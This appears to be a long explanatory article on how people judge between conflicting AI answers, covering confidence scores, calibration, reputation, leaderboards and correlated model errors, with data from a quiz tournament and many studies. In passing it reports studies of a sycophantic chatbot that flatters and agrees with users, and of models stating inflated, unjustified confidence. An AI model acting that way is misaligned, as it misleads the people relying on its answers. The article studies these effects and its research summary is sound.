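Stated confidence is the number or wording that indicates how sure an AI is of its answer. The tournament teams saw numbers, such as RodeRunner's 93% for carbon. Chatbots rarely show a number, so their users must judge by the wording. "The answer is carbon" sounds more certain than "It may be carbon", but the same system could produce either with the same chance of being right.

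To be useful, scores need separation as well as good calibration. Separation is how reliably right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it as the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. Random scores give 50% and perfect ones 100%. Cue validity is a similar measure, but it compares two systems' answers to the same question, while separation compares one system's answers to different questions.

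Calibration is different from how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict which days will be rainy. An AI that put 99% on all its right answers and 98% on all its wrong ones would be badly calibrated, but someone who knew this pattern could use the scores to identify every mistake.

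*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compares two ways of scoring confidence in a small open model's answers. The model answered about 10,700 questions, nearly all of them about a passage it had just received, and got about 80% right. Its confidence scores for its own answers were off by only 7 points on average, but they were hardly any higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and it used only eight different values. A separate scorer, trained on the model's internal state, was off by 22 points but ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 88% of the time. The separate scorer's results are more useful because a conversion table can correct poor calibration but can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the scores don't.

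### Carbon at 93%, nitrogen at 87%

A team can choose the answer with the higher confidence score without knowing the subject. This works if each system's scores track its accuracy, if 90% means the same for both systems, and if the scores remain reliable on questions where the systems disagree.

If all of this was true of the nitrogen question, and the two AIs' errors were independent, there was a 12.1% chance that only RodeRunner was right (0.93 × 0.13) and a 6.1% chance that only Magicarp was (0.87 × 0.07). This gives the two-to-one odds in favour of carbon, or a 66.5% chance. Even perfect scores would have favoured the wrong answer here, as they would in about a third of such cases.

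If two AIs give conflicting answers with confidence scores of 93% and 87%, the first answer is much less certain than its score suggests, because the scores add up to 180% and at most one answer can be right. How the two answers compare depends on the ratio of their odds. A score of 93% means odds of about 13 to one, and 87% means about 7 to one, so the first answer is about twice as likely to be right. The same six-point gap matters less in the middle of the scale and more near the top. At 60% against 54%, the higher-scored answer would be right 56% of the time, and at 99% against 93%, it would be right 88% of the time.

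Shared errors would not weaken the case for carbon. If the two systems tend to miss the same questions, they conflict less often. But the share of questions that only RodeRunner gets right must still exceed the share that only Magicarp gets right by six points, the difference between their accuracies. With fewer conflicts, that gap is a larger fraction of them. Incorrect scores are a more serious problem.

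### When one system overstates its confidence

In a hypothetical example, one system states between 90% and 99% confidence on every question and is right on 60% of them. A second states between 70% and 89% and is right on 80%. The first system's stated confidence is always higher. If their errors are independent, the first alone is right on 12% of questions (0.6 × 0.2) and the second alone on 32% (0.8 × 0.4). A team that follows the higher score therefore picks the right answer in only 27% of the conflicts that have one, compared with 50% for a coin flip, even if the second system is perfectly calibrated.

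Real models differ in this way. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested each of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three times on 200 four-option questions. Some were spatial puzzles or exact calculations, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some concerned facts no model could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models had to state the probability that each answer was right. One person took the same test with internet access and a minute per question. The table shows results for five of the models and the human tester.

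| | Questions right | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 points |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 5.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 9.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 points |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That contrast is weak, because the gaps for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by less than two points and the results varied by about that much between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 make the point better. They were equally accurate, but one had twice the calibration error of the other.

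Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the largest gap, though it was newer than several better-calibrated models. Nearly all its scores were either close to 25%, the level of a random guess, or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to how often it was right. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to understate its accuracy. Someone comparing scores from these two would often side with the much weaker model, although the benchmark did not test such pairs. Scores from stronger models released since then may compare differently.

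Very small models may not produce a usable confidence score. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters give near-maximum confidence scores more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

An AI's confidence score also depends on how its builder asks for it. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), one model faced situations in which it should have been uncertain. It expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to pick a number. The tournament's AIs came from different builders, so two with the same underlying model and the same answer could still give different scores.

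### Scores on the questions in dispute

Calibration is an average over many questions, and it may not hold for the ones on which two systems disagree. Suppose two AIs are both perfectly calibrated on average. The first gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 90 right, with 69 out of 70 on history and 21 out of 30 on music. The second states 80% confidence on the music questions and is right on 80% of them. The two agree on nearly all the history questions, so their conflicts are mostly about music, where the first AI is right only 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the answer with the higher stated confidence is right in only 37% of the music conflicts where one of the two is right.

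A system may not lower its stated confidence after seeing a good argument for the other answer. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested a similar situation in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, using ten models in 60 policy debates. After each of three speeches, the models privately rated their chance of winning. If both sides' ratings were accurate, they would average about 50%. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches, before either side had seen the other's case, and rose to 83.3% by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances above 75%.

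Prasad and Nguyen had models debate copies of themselves and told them their chance of winning was exactly 50%. The models' average stated chance of winning started at 50% but rose to 57.1%. Winning a debate is different from being right, and a model could have reason to raise its estimate if it argued better than it expected. But both sides can't have become more likely to win, so at least some of the increase was unjustified.

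### The more confident of two people

Psychologists have tested the same rule on people. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had 38 people decide which of two briefly shown displays contained an odd item, and state their confidence. He paired them only in the analysis, so partners never talked. He adjusted the ratings to give everyone the same average and spread, so that habitually confident people wouldn't win every time, and then took the more confident member's answer on each trial.

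The more confident answer was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. The gain appeared in 18 of the 19 pairs. It also appeared when Koriat asked which of two European countries had the larger area or population.

He then separated the questions that most people got right from those that most got wrong, using judgments of line length and shape area.

| | Questions most people got right | Questions most people got wrong |
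|---|---|---|
| More confident member | 85.9% | 19.9% |
| Better member | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Less confident member | 79.3% | 31.9% |

On the misleading questions, the less confident person was the better choice. Koriat gives the example of two people deciding on a country's capital. The more confident person is probably right when the choice is between Oslo and Copenhagen for Norway, but probably wrong when it is between Canberra and Sydney for Australia.

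According to Koriat, people arrive at an answer by drawing on a handful of memories and impressions, and feel confident if most of these favour the same option. Because people share much of this material, they tend to feel surest about the answer that most of them choose. Koriat (2015) also argues in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* that confidence follows how popular an answer is rather than whether it is correct.

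The percentages in the table include questions on which both members gave the same answer, so they understate how much confidence matters when the members disagree. Koriat found almost no correlation between the two members' answers. If their errors were independent, the more confident person was right in about 61% of disagreements on the ordinary questions and 34% on the misleading ones. At those rates, choosing the more confident person's answer beats a coin flip unless misleading questions make up more than about two fifths of the disagreements.

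A person who doesn't know the answer to a question usually can't tell whether the question is misleading. In a report by the British Psychological Society, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig asked whether anything could identify misleading questions in advance. The same difficulty could arise with two AIs that have learned from much the same text, since a common misconception may appear in it more often than the truth. Quiz questions that target AI weaknesses may include unusually many misleading ones.

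### Putting two systems on one scale

Gor and colleagues report that confidence scores worked within a single model but not across models. They have little direct evidence from players' choices, because players based only 11 choices on stated confidence, and six of those were right. But the examples above show why scores from different systems may need converting before anyone compares them.

The simplest way to convert a system's stated confidence is to replace it with how often the system's past answers at that confidence were right. Suppose RodeRunner's answers at around 93% had been right 70% of the time, and Magicarp's at around 87% had been right 85% of the time. The chance that carbon is correct would then fall from 66.5% to 29%. This method needs many graded answers to similar questions, and as the music example shows, a record from one subject may not hold in another.

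Koriat's adjustment doesn't need graded answers, because it only gives each person's ratings the same average and spread. This removes habitual overconfidence, but it also removes differences in confidence that reflect real differences in skill. If one AI is right on 80% of questions and another on 60%, the first should have a higher average confidence rating, but the adjustment would make their averages equal.

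Another option is to have every system score every answer. *Who Should Lead Decoding Now?* (2026) tests this with diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. If each model scores only its own output, an overconfident model tends to win. Choosing the output with the highest average score from all the models gave better results. The method requires access to the models' internal probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold.

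A separate program could also score both answers from the text alone. Alves and Vermeersch trained three such programs on graded answers, using only the passage, the question and the answer. The programs ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 80% of the time, compared with about 88% for the scorer that used the model's internal state. But they were trained on a single model's answers, and the whole approach carried over only modestly to new sets of questions.

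Better confidence scores may also be available from signals inside the models. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of their accuracy, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence they state. Adjusting the models' internal activity to align the two made the stated scores more accurate. None of this work tested whether people choose better between two AIs when their scores are on the same scale.

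### How people use the scores

People respond to confidence scores, at least when a single AI advises them. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. After answering each one alone, participants saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on half the puzzles. Accuracy rose by 20 points where the confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points where it was "miscalibrated".

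Fregosi and colleagues called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. This comparison is more extreme than the terms suggest, because one cue was always right and the other always wrong, while real confidence scores fall somewhere in between. The experiment does show that people follow the confidence label, since they were more likely to accept wrong advice when it came with high confidence and to reject right advice when it came with low confidence.

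People also seem to have trouble noticing when confidence scores are unreliable. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants trusted an overconfident or underconfident AI about as much as a well-calibrated one. They followed too much of the overconfident AI's advice and too little of the underconfident AI's. Someone using both at once would presumably lean towards the overconfident one.

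*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment to a choice between answers with confidence scores. In it, 201 people tried to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs, choosing from six labels ranked by an AI. About half the participants also saw the probability for each label. This group was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranking.

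Both groups could see which label the AI ranked highest, so the probabilities added only the size of that label's lead. This information apparently helped, but always choosing the AI's top label would have been right 59% of the time. The probabilities also came from a single model and so shared a scale, which makes this task easier than comparing two AIs.

Participants in the experiment said they knew more about animals than plants. Seeing the probabilities raised accuracy by 4 points on animals and 7 on plants, so the probabilities may help more when people know less. People who knew more were also less confident when they saw the probabilities. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that people treat an AI as an expert or as a second opinion depending on how much they already know.

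### What people read into the wording

Without a number, readers have to infer confidence from the text, and much of the useful information is lost. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which 301 people saw answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the confidence calculated from the models' internal probabilities.

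The models' internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations ranked the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Readers adjusted their estimates in the right direction. They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A person comparing two AIs could therefore assume that the AI with the longer explanation is more certain.

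Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers were better at telling which of these responses were right, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer than the one they doubted. A second AI might have supplied one, so wording that matches the model's confidence could help more when people are choosing between two answers, though the experiment did not test this.

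Hedges help only if they appear on the answers that are wrong. For *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where an AI was wrong. Acceptance of wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When the researchers instead placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct turns. Acceptance then fell by about 16 points on hedged wrong turns and 18 points on all correct turns, and neither drop was statistically significant. Hedges placed this way seem to have made people more wary in general without helping them spot the errors.

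#### The penalty for hedging

People who compare two texts tend to mark down the one that hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined comparisons of the kind developers use to train chatbots. Raters had a clear bias against expressions of doubt. They did not favour emphatic language, and chose plain text 9% more often than text with added words of certainty. When two AI answers conflict, the one that expresses uncertainty may therefore be at a disadvantage if the other does not, though emphatic wording is little help.

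Preferring the answer without a hedge is sensible if hedges mark real doubt, but training AIs on such preferences can remove the hedges. In that study, the models trained this way used more words of certainty than of doubt, while the versions without this training did the opposite. If developers train two AIs this way, both may sound equally firm, and their wording would then no longer help a team choose between them.

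An assertive tone can also make factual errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers varied how assertive a model's responses were and compared the errors crowd workers found with those found by more careful annotators. The crowd workers trusted assertive responses more and missed more of the factual errors in them.

#### Confidence that nobody stated

People attribute confidence to an AI even when it has expressed none. In Colombatto and Fleming's *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), participants watched a person and a robot pick which of two images contained a faint pattern. The two performed identically, but participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46. They also took faster responses as a sign of greater confidence, which could mislead anyone comparing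 two AIs that run at different speeds.

In another of their experiments, 57 people first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but the one with the better record still seemed more confident to participants. A person who picks the AI that seems surer may partly be relying on its reputation.

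## Reputation

Reputation is what people believe about a system's general reliability, based on watching it or on what others tell them. Gor and colleagues quote a tournament player who relied on it when urging teammates to "trust System 1, not System 7, bro". Teammates could follow that advice without knowing the subject or reading any explanations.

A system's reputation can rest on different kinds of evidence. An observed track record consists of answers people have seen and checked. An advertised accuracy figure is someone else's count of correct answers, usually on questions the user never saw. A brand name identifies only who built the system, and the company can replace the model without changing the name. Each kind of evidence can also concern one subject or all of them, and a system with a good overall record may be poor at a particular subject, such as music.

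### Backing the system with the better record

Choosing the answer from the AI system with the better record makes sense if past accuracy predicts accuracy on the current question, the team has seen enough answers to know which system is better, and the better system also tends to be the correct one when the two disagree.

When two systems answer the same set of questions, the one with more right answers is also right in most of the conflicts where exactly one of them is right. But that majority can be small. If one system is right 70% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent, only the first is right on 28% of questions and only the second on 18%, so the first is right in 60.9% of these conflicts. With accuracies of 80% and 50%, the figure is 80%.

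A team can also learn which system is better only from questions that exactly one of them gets right. If the systems are right 70% and 60% of the time, the team needs about 55 such questions for a 95% chance that the better system has more right answers. Exactly one system is right on 46% of questions, so the team would have to see about 120 questions in total. If the systems are right 80% and 50% of the time, seven such questions are enough, and the team would see that many in about 14 questions.

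A tournament team that won ten of the 20 tossups in a game saw 30 bonus parts with the same two AIs. If one AI is right 70% of the time and the other 60%, exactly one of them would be right on about 14 of those parts. After 15 such cases, the better AI has more correct answers about 81% of the time. A team that then sides with whichever AI has the better record will be right in about 57% of later conflicts, because that AI is sometimes the weaker one.

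An AI's past accuracy in one subject may also fail to carry over to another. Suppose one AI is right on 90% of science questions and 50% of literature questions, and a second is right on 60% of both. If there are equal numbers of science and literature questions, their overall accuracies are again 70% and 60%, and a team that always backs the first AI is right in 60.9% of conflicts. But that team is right in 86% of science conflicts and only 40% of literature conflicts. If it backed the second AI on literature, it would be right in 72% of all conflicts. However, it would need about 65 literature conflicts to have a 95% chance of ranking the two AIs correctly on that subject.

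### Drafting AIs known only by nickname

Before each round of the in-person tournament, each team chose two AI teammates. Teams made their first picks in order from lowest score to highest, and their second picks in reverse order. No two teams could have the same AI in a round. Online and in the playoffs, the two opponents drafted before each game instead.

The AIs' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, so teams had a lot to learn about which ones were reliable. Teams could see which AIs buzzed on tossups and whether they were right, but saw bonus answers only from their own two AIs, and only after winning the tossup.

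Gor and colleagues converted the picks into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, and compared them with the AIs' performance. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Draft order compared with | Online tournament | In-person tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Share of buzzes right | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Share of first buzzes right | 0.71 | 0.67 |
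| Points from tossups | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Points from bonuses | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| All points together | 0.57 | 0.76 |

All ten correlations are positive, so teams tended to prefer the better AIs. But each tournament had only eight systems, so each figure is imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9 for the online bonus figure and from just above zero to 0.95 for the in-person one, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Gor and colleagues note that in-person players talked more about the AIs. If so, some teams' beliefs came from other teams, and several low opinions of an AI could stem from one memorable mistake.

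It is unclear how much of this the players learned by watching. According to the paper's main text, they knew nothing about the AIs at first and saw only nicknames, but its ethics statement says participants received information about model types and skill levels. If so, the draft order partly reflects what the organisers told them.

Each nickname also covered two different systems. System 3 used a chain of GPT-4.1 models for tossups and a single call to DeepSeek V3 for bonuses, so watching it buzz on tossups gave teams little direct evidence about the bonus answers they would later have to judge.

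The draft order affected how useful reputation could be within a team. The lowest-scoring team had the first and last picks, so its two AIs would have differed most in reputation. The top team's picks were consecutive, so it had less reason to prefer one AI over the other.

### When to silence a teammate

Teams also acted on reputation when they muted an AI, which barred it from buzzing on tossups for the rest of the game. One tossup began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. An AI buzzed with Willy Wonka at 90% confidence, but the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

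An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. Teams also considered the subject, muting AIs up to 30% more on difficult topics such as music and spatial reasoning, and letting them play on literature and military history, where the AIs did well.

Muting raised the average score of eight of the nine teams, and these teams got 79% of the largest possible gain. The exception was a strong team that muted too readily. The gains are estimates, because when an AI buzzes early and gets the answer wrong, nobody knows whether a human teammate would have got it right.

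Only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. Teams could time their decisions badly and still do well because the best moment is defined with perfect foresight. It depends on which questions the AI is about to get wrong, which teams can't know from its track record.

Decisions that came too early were 9.8 questions early on average. The paper also reports that the average decision came 3.4 questions too early, which does not fit its other figures. Even if every late decision had been just one question late, the average decision would have been only about one question early.

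### Learning over the rounds

Discernment rose over the rounds from 27.1% to 75.0% in the preprint, and to 87.5% in the version Gor and colleagues published in *Findings of the ACL*. The share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over the bonus rounds.

Gor and colleagues argue that teams learned to tell good AI answers from bad ones, since blind deference would have kept discernment near 50%. But 27.1% is well below 50%, so either teams began by trusting the wrong AI, or the measure counts cases in which they rejected both. The preprint's range is also hard to reconcile with the overall success rate of 83.3% for players who did not know the answer, which is higher than either end of the range. The range may describe only the hardest questions, where the gains were clearest, and it may be based on few decisions.

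Other things also changed over the rounds. Weaker teams dropped out in the knockout playoffs that ended the tournament, and the playoff draft gave the remaining teams better access to the AIs they preferred. What players had learned about the AIs may have driven the improvement, but they cited reputation in only 13 of their 307 choices between conflicting AIs. Nine of those 13 choices were right.

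### Choosing an adviser with and without feedback

The tournament players could see whether AIs had buzzed correctly, but in ordinary use people often never find out which answers were right. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested how this affects which adviser people choose. Across nine experiments, 360 people worked with two computer-generated advisers in turn, then chose which one to hear from on each new question. Some judged which of two boxes held more dots. Others gave dates for twentieth-century events, and some of this group learned the right answer after each question.

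| Choice of adviser | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeing | 54% | 49% | 83% |

Without feedback, people leaned towards the adviser that agreed with them more often, but this preference disappeared with feedback. When one adviser was accurate and the other agreeable, people without feedback showed no overall preference, though individuals ranged from always choosing the accurate adviser to always choosing the agreeable one.

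The lack of preference reduced people's accuracy. In the dots task, the accurate adviser raised their accuracy by five percentage points and the agreeable one lowered it by one, yet they chose the accurate one only 54% of the time.

Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Psychology of advisor choice* describes a 2021 result by Pescetelli and Yeung. When people got no feedback, advisers who agreed with them more often influenced them more than equally accurate advisers who agreed less often. Someone who uses two AIs without checking their answers may likewise come to trust the one that usually agrees with them, even though it will be less useful on questions they get wrong.

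Even with feedback, people chose the better adviser less often than they could have. In the accuracy comparison, participants saw 15 answers from each of two advisers on dates, one right 80% of the time and the other 59%. Counting right answers would have ranked the two correctly about 90% of the time, but people chose the better adviser only 67% of the time. Some may have wanted to hear from both. The 83% result came from a much easier comparison, in which the accurate adviser's dates were off by about four years on average and the agreeable one's by about 16.

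### Published accuracy figures

When people have no track record to judge an AI by, they can use a published accuracy figure. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested how such figures affect reliance on a single AI. They gave 545 people transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and the researchers told about half the participants how many it got right.

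| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy shown | Final accuracy, hidden | Final accuracy, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

Participants who did not know the AI's accuracy expected it to be about 60% and switched answers about equally often, whichever AI they had. With the worst AI, their final answers were five percentage points less accurate than their first guesses. Participants who knew the AI's accuracy avoided this loss. The two groups' final accuracies were similar only because the informed group's first guesses were less accurate. The 60% AI's accuracy matched what people already expected, and knowing it changed little.

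Even after disclosure, people still switched to the worst AI's guess on 14% of the transcripts, although it was right less often than a random pick among three contestants. The disclosed figure was unusually informative because it covered the same five transcripts that the participants were judging. A published benchmark score covers other questions, so users have to guess how well it applies to theirs.

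A warning in words may have less effect than a number. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter and agree with its user. Labels disclosing this lowered people's trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how susceptible they were to its advice. The result may not apply to factual questions, because personal dilemmas have no correct answer to check against.

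### Errors in one task, trust in another

A system's mistakes on one task can affect how much people trust it on another. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people predicted how much water two invented crops needed. They got a helpful rule for one crop but had to work out the other for themselves. After seeing the AI's errors on each crop in 20 example rounds and ten practice rounds, they decided whether to use its predictions or their own.

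In groups where the AI's predictions for the easier crop were as good as possible, people delegated 46% of these predictions to it when it was also good at the harder crop, but only 35% when it made systematic errors on the harder crop. In a second version, where water needs varied at random less often but by larger amounts, the shares were 52% and 41%.

Judging a system by its work on a similar task can make sense, but these participants had already seen the AI's record on the crop in question. In the second version, errors on the harder crop did not significantly change their estimates of the AI's accuracy on the easier one, yet they still delegated less.

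The effect differed between the two crops. When the AI made errors on the easier crop, delegation of the harder one fell from 78% to 73% in the first version, a drop that could be due to chance, and rose from 71% to 82% in the second. Erlei and colleagues had not expected the rise. People may have relied on the AI more for the harder crop because they had no good rule of their own.

*Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) found a similar effect across languages. Bilingual writers used an AI assistant to write one charity advertisement in English and one in Spanish. Those who started in English used the English drafting tool 28 times, while those who started in Spanish used it only ten times. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because writers used the Spanish tool more when it came second. But each group had only 16 writers, and a few heavy users could account for much of the difference.

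Such spillover could lead a team to reject an AI's chemistry answer because the AI had failed on music questions. In the earlier example with science and literature, the team would give up the system that was right in 86% of science conflicts.

### Brand names and rankings

A familiar brand may influence people on questions where they have no track record to go by. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to questions about digital circuits. The researchers left the names visible to include the influence of brands. This made the setting realistic, but the study cannot separate a preference for a brand from a preference for its answers. A cleaner test would show different people the same two answers with the names swapped.

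Direct experience may not be enough to choose well either. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), participants chose between two AI agents to make decisions for them. One agent relied on the participant's written instructions and the other on their past choices. Participants mostly chose the agent they believed was better, but they overestimated the difference. The share who picked the agent that actually matched their preferences better was not significantly above 50%.

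Published rankings draw on far more comparisons than one person could make, but they may measure popularity instead of accuracy. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site that ranks chatbots by users' votes and reactions. Its developers call the positions "indicative rather than definitive" and warn that the rankings depend on who votes and what voters ask. Users of Search Arena favoured replies with irrelevant citations almost as much as replies with supporting citations, so a ranking based on such votes can reward features that do not make answers more accurate.

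A company can also raise its position without building better models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates a company that privately tests several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, another ranking based on votes, and submits only the one with the highest score. Each score is partly luck, so the highest of several tends to overstate how good the model is. With ten equally good versions, the top score averages about 1.5 standard errors too high. In the simulation, a company whose models were weaker on average used this method to overtake a rival that tested only one version.

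## Agreement with another AI or with one's own first answer

Two AI teammates may give the same answer and disagree with the team's own, or only one of them may agree with the team's first answer. A larger panel of AIs may split three to two. In all these situations, people can decide by counting votes, which is quick and requires no knowledge of the subject.

A second vote may add no evidence, as in Goldman's example of a disciple who believes whatever his guru says. When two AI systems agree, the value of the second answer depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

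### What a second AI's agreement adds

If two AIs each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of questions, and their shared answer is right in 94% of those cases (64 / 68), compared with 80% for one AI alone.

If the errors are correlated, both AIs are wrong more often. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. With error rates e₁ and e₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors, the share of questions that both get wrong is

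e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means two equally accurate AIs miss exactly the same questions. The table shows the formula's results for the two AIs that are right 80% of the time.

| Correlation between errors | AIs agree | Shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 87% |
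| 1 | 100% | 80% |

As the correlation rises, the AIs agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Someone who sees two systems agree on nearly everything can't tell whether both are very reliable or are nearly copies of each other.

Agreement between two AIs is better evidence on an open question, because they can be wrong in different ways. In the tournament, both AIs were right on 41.2% of questions and both wrong on 22.4%. If all the systems had been equally accurate, the correlation between the two AIs' errors would be about 0.25. A shared answer would have been right 85% of the time if two wrong AIs gave the same wrong answer a third of the time, and 75% of the time if they did so 60% of the time. Gor and colleagues do not report how often wrong answers matched.

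### How often language models share a mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The first covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and the second covered 71 models and about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

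Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Agreement between two strong models is still good evidence, because they are rarely both wrong. Suppose two AIs are each right 90% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.4, and they choose the same wrong answer in 80% of the cases where both are wrong. When they agree, they are right 96% of the time. Two weaker AIs, each right 60% of the time with independent errors and a one-in-three chance of matching when both are wrong, are right 87% of the time when they agree. But agreement improves accuracy by only six percentage points over one strong AI alone, compared with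 27 points over one weaker AI.

Shared mistakes can also make a majority vote worse than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

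How much the models' errors overlap depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models tested failed the same 5% or so of questions in a mathematics set. In a set of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of the 52 models got each question right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts shared errors into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For k models whose errors have an average correlation r, the formula is

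effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, two such models are worth 1.4 votes, three are worth 1.7 and five are worth just under two. The total would stay below 2.6 with any number of models.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. On the remaining 29 questions, all nine chose the same wrong label. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Answers were marked against the majority view of 100 human annotators, who had often disagreed, so some of the 29 errors may have been defensible readings.

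#### Pairing models from different companies

Consulting models from different developers may do little to prevent them from agreeing on a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models using probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. The average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. However, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families.

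The formula shows why diversity helped so little. If two models each have a 10% error rate, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces how often both are wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%. Someone choosing a second AI would therefore usually gain more from its accuracy than from its making different errors from the first.

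### When both AIs contradict the team

The tournament teams nearly always deferred to their two AIs when the AIs agreed. They kept a wrong answer in about three of 417 cases where the AIs agreed and could have helped, according to the paper's breakdown of reliance errors. The 375 agreement decisions in the cue table show the same pattern.

Such deference does harm when the team is right and the AIs share a wrong answer. Gor and colleagues write that over-reliance rises above 10% in this situation, but their table shows 0.0% for cases where the AIs agreed. The figure in the text may come from a neighbouring column, which shows 12.9% (eight of 62 cases). That column covers cases where the team's first answer was right and neither AI supported it, whether or not the AIs agreed with each other.

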